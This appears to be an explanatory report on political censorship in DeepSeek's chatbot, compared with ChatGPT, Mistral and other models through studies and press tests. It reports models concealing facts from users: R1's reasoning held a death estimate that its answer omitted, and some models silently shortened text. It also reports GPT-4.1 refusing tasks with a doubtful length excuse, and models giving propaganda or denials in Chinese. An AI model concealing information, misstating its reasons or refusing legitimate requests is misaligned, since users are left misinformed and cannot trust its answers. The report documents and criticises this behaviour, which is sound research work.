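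For *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara queried R1 through DeepSeek's interface for programmers, which bypasses the app but still runs on the company's servers. In February and March 2025, they asked it in Chinese to comment on 646 topics, each linked to at least one article that Chinese censors had suppressed. Only 12 topics got no answer. Four produced the error "Content Exists Risk" and eight produced an empty reply.

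For another 72 topics, R1's reasoning used words from the topic, but its final answer contained none of them. Neither pattern appeared with 20 comparison topics unrelated to China, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II. Counting words is a crude measure, since an answer can address a subject without repeating its name. R1 returned both its reasoning and an answer in those 72 cases, so a user who saw only the answer would have had no deletion or error message to show that anything was missing.

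## How were the reports read, and did the deletions continue?

Isaac Stone Fish, a China analyst who founded the business intelligence firm Strategy Risks, was the most alarmed by the January reports. He told CNN that it could be "catastrophic" if DeepSeek became a global leader in AI, because people would lose some of their ability to think openly about China. He said the app presented the country as a "utopian Communist state that has never existed".

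Stone Fish's warning, which McCarthy quotes, fits the answers the app left on the screen better than the ones it deleted. McCarthy had seen R1 write that Beijing's security law had eroded civil liberties in Hong Kong. The warning also depends on users believing the app, which none of the January tests examined.

### Was DeepSeek unusual?

Michael Caster of Article 19 told Meyer that DeepSeek's controls matched those of Baidu's earlier Ernie Bot. He wanted governments that worry about China's influence over AI to promote rights-based norms and standards as well as invest in technology.

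Ron Deibert, who directs the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital censorship, did think it unusual that DeepSeek censored users abroad. He told NBC News, in *On DeepSeek, you can watch AI navigate censorship in real time*, that Chinese apps typically censor users in mainland China and try to avoid censoring anyone else. His group had not detected political censorship of international users in the other Chinese apps it had investigated. His view is compatible with Caster's, because Caster was comparing the subjects that chatbots avoid, while Deibert was comparing the users whom companies censor. Deibert expected the practice to change as public discussion grew. If he meant that DeepSeek would relax its controls abroad, tests later in 2025 contradicted him.

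Aaron Snoswell, who researches AI accountability at the Queensland University of Technology, compared DeepSeek's methods with those of American companies. Developers commonly write a policy on what a model may discuss, have workers judge sample answers against it, and train the model on those judgements. DeepSeek had said in a research paper that it used this technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback. "That's how every other company makes these models behave better," Snoswell told CNN. He thought a Chinese company had probably put China's official values into its policy. He also said that DeepSeek, like all AI companies, would set rules that trigger a fixed response to certain words or topics.

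Snoswell was guessing at what the policy contained, but later studies of R1 and of DeepSeek's network traffic found both trained refusals and a separate filter. His comparison concerns only the technique, which companies can use to suppress either bomb-making instructions or the history of a massacre.

### The Chinese embassy and DeepSeek

NBC News asked the Chinese embassy about the apparent censorship. Embassy spokesperson Liu Pengyu replied by email that "artificial intelligence is not outside the law" and that China, like every other government, manages AI according to law. Liu also dismissed reports of mass detention and forced labour in Xinjiang and Tibet as lies.

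The statement does not deny the censorship. Nor does it explain why DeepSeek should censor Americans, which the Chinese rules do not require.

DeepSeek did not immediately respond to NBC News. CNN had also contacted the company, and its article contains no reply. Later that year, DeepSeek did not answer questions from the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders. The closest the company has come to an explanation is still the partial description of its filter in the R1 paper.

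### Do Western chatbots censor too?

Some users objected in January that ChatGPT was no freer. Talbot reports two comparisons posted on X, both about Israel. One user asked each chatbot for a YouTube video on how a pro-Israel lobby group "controls" the US government. DeepSeek gave several links, while ChatGPT gave none and recommended looking for "diverse perspectives". Another user asked for a line of code that would print an accusation that the US was backing genocide against Palestinians. DeepSeek supplied it without comment, while ChatGPT urged the user to be careful with sensitive topics.

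NBC News asked DeepSeek and ChatGPT the same ten questions on 28 January. DeepSeek declined to answer or took an explicitly pro-Beijing position every time, while ChatGPT's answers were more neutral or closer to non-Chinese sources. When asked about China's "Great Firewall", DeepSeek once opened with almost the same sentence as ChatGPT, describing the firewall as a system of censorship and surveillance, and then deleted the whole answer. In another run, it left up an answer that did not mention censorship. All ten questions were about subjects that are sensitive in China, so the test could not show whether ChatGPT had forbidden subjects of its own.

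In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) used a much broader set of topics. They took 401 from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that researchers had found to be heavily censored on the Chinese internet. They matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and translated every page into Chinese. Every two weeks in the summer of 2025, a program sent the pages to the models with the instruction "repeat after me". The researchers counted a refusal when a model returned an error or a recognisable refusal phrase instead of the text.

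| Model and language | Refusals on Chinese sensitive topics | Refusals on all topics |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, English | 31.4% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek, Chinese | 30.5% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1, English | 4.9% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5, English | 0.4% | 1.2% |

DeepSeek's average refusal rate on the Chinese topics was 30.9%, more than six times GPT-4.1's, but GPT-4.1 refused more often across all topics. Its refusals centred on pages about American politicians, above all Joe Biden, and in 69.8% of cases it gave the length of the text as a reason. That reason is doubtful because GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the page on the persecution of Uyghurs as too long, yet repeated longer pages more than 380 times.

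The study also gives some support to the users who complained about Israel. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, though OpenAI had announced no change, while GPT-5's refusals did not rise. Each topic had only about ten pages, so the increase reflects just a few of them, and it came seven months after the posts on X.

These figures show how often the chatbots refused the unusual task of repeating an encyclopedia page, not how often they refuse ordinary questions. The researchers used the companies' APIs, so they could not see the app delete anything. DeepSeek's refusals often arrived as the error "Content Exists Risk", and a block on the input could have caused many of them, because the request already contained the forbidden text. The count also leaves out responses that silently altered or shortened the text instead of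 openly refusing, which the researchers noticed in newer models such as GPT-5.

The users were right that American companies also limit their chatbots, but DeepSeek's limits cover different subjects and fall heavily on criticism of one government. The limits also come from different sources. China's internet regulator audits chatbots for their handling of political questions, and in a campaign from April to July 2025 it had companies improve their blocking of politically sensitive content. OpenAI writes its own policies, though governments can still influence them. In July 2025, the Trump administration announced that federal agencies would buy only "ideologically neutral" models. Dai and colleagues could only speculate about whether political pressure prompted the changes they recorded at OpenAI.

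### A comparison of nine models

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan of Stanford and Xu of Princeton tested four Chinese models and five American ones with 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that censors had suppressed on social media. They asked each model every question in 100 separate conversations. They tested most of the models in 2023, and DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025.

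When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused to answer about 36% of the time. Refusal rates for the other Chinese models ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan, and for the American models from 0% to 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, meaning they left out the key facts of a correct answer, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

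Pan and Xu considered whether something other than regulation could explain why Chinese models refused more often than American ones. Chinese-language training data reflects decades of censorship, which should make any model refuse more often in Chinese than in English. All the models did, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, which should not have happened if the Chinese models were simply weaker. ChatGLM, the Chinese model with the fewest refusals, was also the only one whose version predated the August 2023 rules.

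This makes regulation a likely cause but does not prove it, as Pan and Xu acknowledge. ChatGLM's openness, for example, may come from its origins in academic research. Pan and Xu also used APIs for their main test, so their 36% does not include deletions in the app. In separate manual tests, they saw services shut down and delete whole conversations.

### Answers that look normal

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a group that studies Chinese media, argued in early 2025 that journalists were asking DeepSeek the wrong questions. They mostly asked about the "Three T's", Tiananmen, Taiwan and Tibet, where a refusal was predictable. Chinese propaganda also relies on what the Communist Party calls "guiding public opinion", which includes stressing some facts and drowning out others, and a reader may not notice when an answer does this.

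Colville's main example was the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, when thousands of children died in badly built schools. Chinese media are allowed to discuss the disaster, but only along approved lines. Colville asked R1 in Chinese how many schoolchildren had died in such buildings. R1 praised the government's rescue work and "deep sorrow" but gave no number, though its reasoning trace mentioned an official estimate of about 5,000 and the need to avoid "negative comments about the government". In English, R1 cited Western sources and discussed criticism of the authorities.

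Colville also asked a supposedly uncensored copy of the model, in English, how many people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese. It answered 50% to 60%, then questioned the wording of the surveys. When Colville asked how many people in the UK identify as Scottish, it gave a percentage without such doubts. That is only one control question, and the copy was a smaller model that outside programmers had modified. The earthquake answer is stronger evidence because R1's trace included a figure that its answer left out.

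CEPA, an American think tank, reports that Estonia's foreign intelligence service tested DeepSeek on Estonian security and warned in 2026 that it "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers". *DeepSeek for healthcare* cites a US government evaluation that also listed censorship among DeepSeek's risks.

Western models can give slanted answers too, especially in Chinese. *Model Audit*, a comparison of commercial models from American and Chinese companies, found that all of them described China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Mendès France (2026), in *Europe, we have a problem*, asked the French model Mistral Medium about camps in Xinjiang. Of its 70 answers in Chinese, 69 denied that the camps existed, while none of its ten answers in French and English did. No Chinese law requires a French company to deny the camps, so the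 more likely cause is training data that contains a lot of Chinese state media.

The effect of language is less clear for DeepSeek. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English, the reverse of Colville's experience. Ko is a Taiwanese legislator, and answers passed only if they acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty, so a neutral account of the dispute could fail.

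Chinese models also do not all behave alike. For *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, and its answer began with "Yes".

### Deletions after March 2025

The app was still deleting answers months after the January reports. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Censors Tiananmen Content, Shares Data with Beijing* (2025), an AI incident database entry dated 3 June, mentions a brief factual answer that was then censored. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news articles, so it is weak evidence by itself.

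A better-documented case comes from MRC Free Speech America's *CCP Censors AI Chabot DeepSeek* (2025). MRC is a conservative American media watchdog, and its article is openly hostile to DeepSeek, but it gives the date, the settings and the exact prompt, and its staff recorded the screen. On 11 August 2025, with R1 and web search turned on, they asked DeepSeek about protests that had taken place in China a week earlier. The protests had begun in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, after a video of girls bullying a schoolmate spread online.

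DeepSeek wrote a long answer with a timeline of the protest and a section on how the authorities had censored news of it. The usual "current scope" message then replaced the answer. Since the events were only days old, the model must have taken its account from the web. This fits the traffic recordings from March, in which DeepSeek blocked answers far more often after completing a search.

Reporters Without Borders saw the same behaviour in its tests for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, some of which it ran in July 2025 or later. Its staff set their accounts' location to New York and the language to simplified Chinese, then gave DeepSeek V3, Ernie and Qwen more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. When they asked DeepSeek to list China's Nobel laureates, it named several scientists, but the entire answer disappeared as soon as it reached "Liu", the start of Liu Xiaobo's name.

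The question and most of the answer were harmless, which suggests that a filter was checking the model's output. Liu is one of China's most common surnames, so the filter had probably matched more of the name than had appeared on screen. DeepSeek also deleted a comparison of the leadership styles of Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. Reporters Without Borders believed that Xi's name had triggered the block and described the deleted text as "pre-written", but an answer generated live would have looked the same.

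The most recent evidence is from November 2025, when Gazzetta asked DeepSeek hundreds of questions in Traditional Chinese about labour rights. Answers again broke off mid-sentence and disappeared, replaced this time by the message "I cannot answer this question."

Gazzetta concluded that the filter responds to meaning as well as words. Some answers that mentioned strikes stayed and others were deleted, depending on what the answer argued. DeepSeek discussed strikes as passing events but blocked descriptions of independent unions as a lasting force. It also tended to block answers that accused officials of cynical motives. This pattern would be consistent with the language model judge described in DeepSeek's R1 paper.

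But Gazzetta gives no counts, and it describes its explanation, that one system writes and another checks, as an inference. A long enough list of banned phrases could produce some of the same results. So could chance, because whether DeepSeek blocked an output often varied between identical runs in March. To rule out chance, Gazzetta would have had to repeat each version many times and publish how often DeepSeek deleted it.

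DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026. As of December 2026, no tests of the app since that release appear to have been published, so Gazzetta's is still the latest evidence of a deletion.

According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, the German company Aleph Alpha asked several models 967 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. Outside the app, DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro, refused about two thirds of them. Aleph Alpha sells AI to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign systems, so it has a commercial interest in such results. If the model in the app refuses as often, users will see more outright refusals and fewer deletions than in January 2025.
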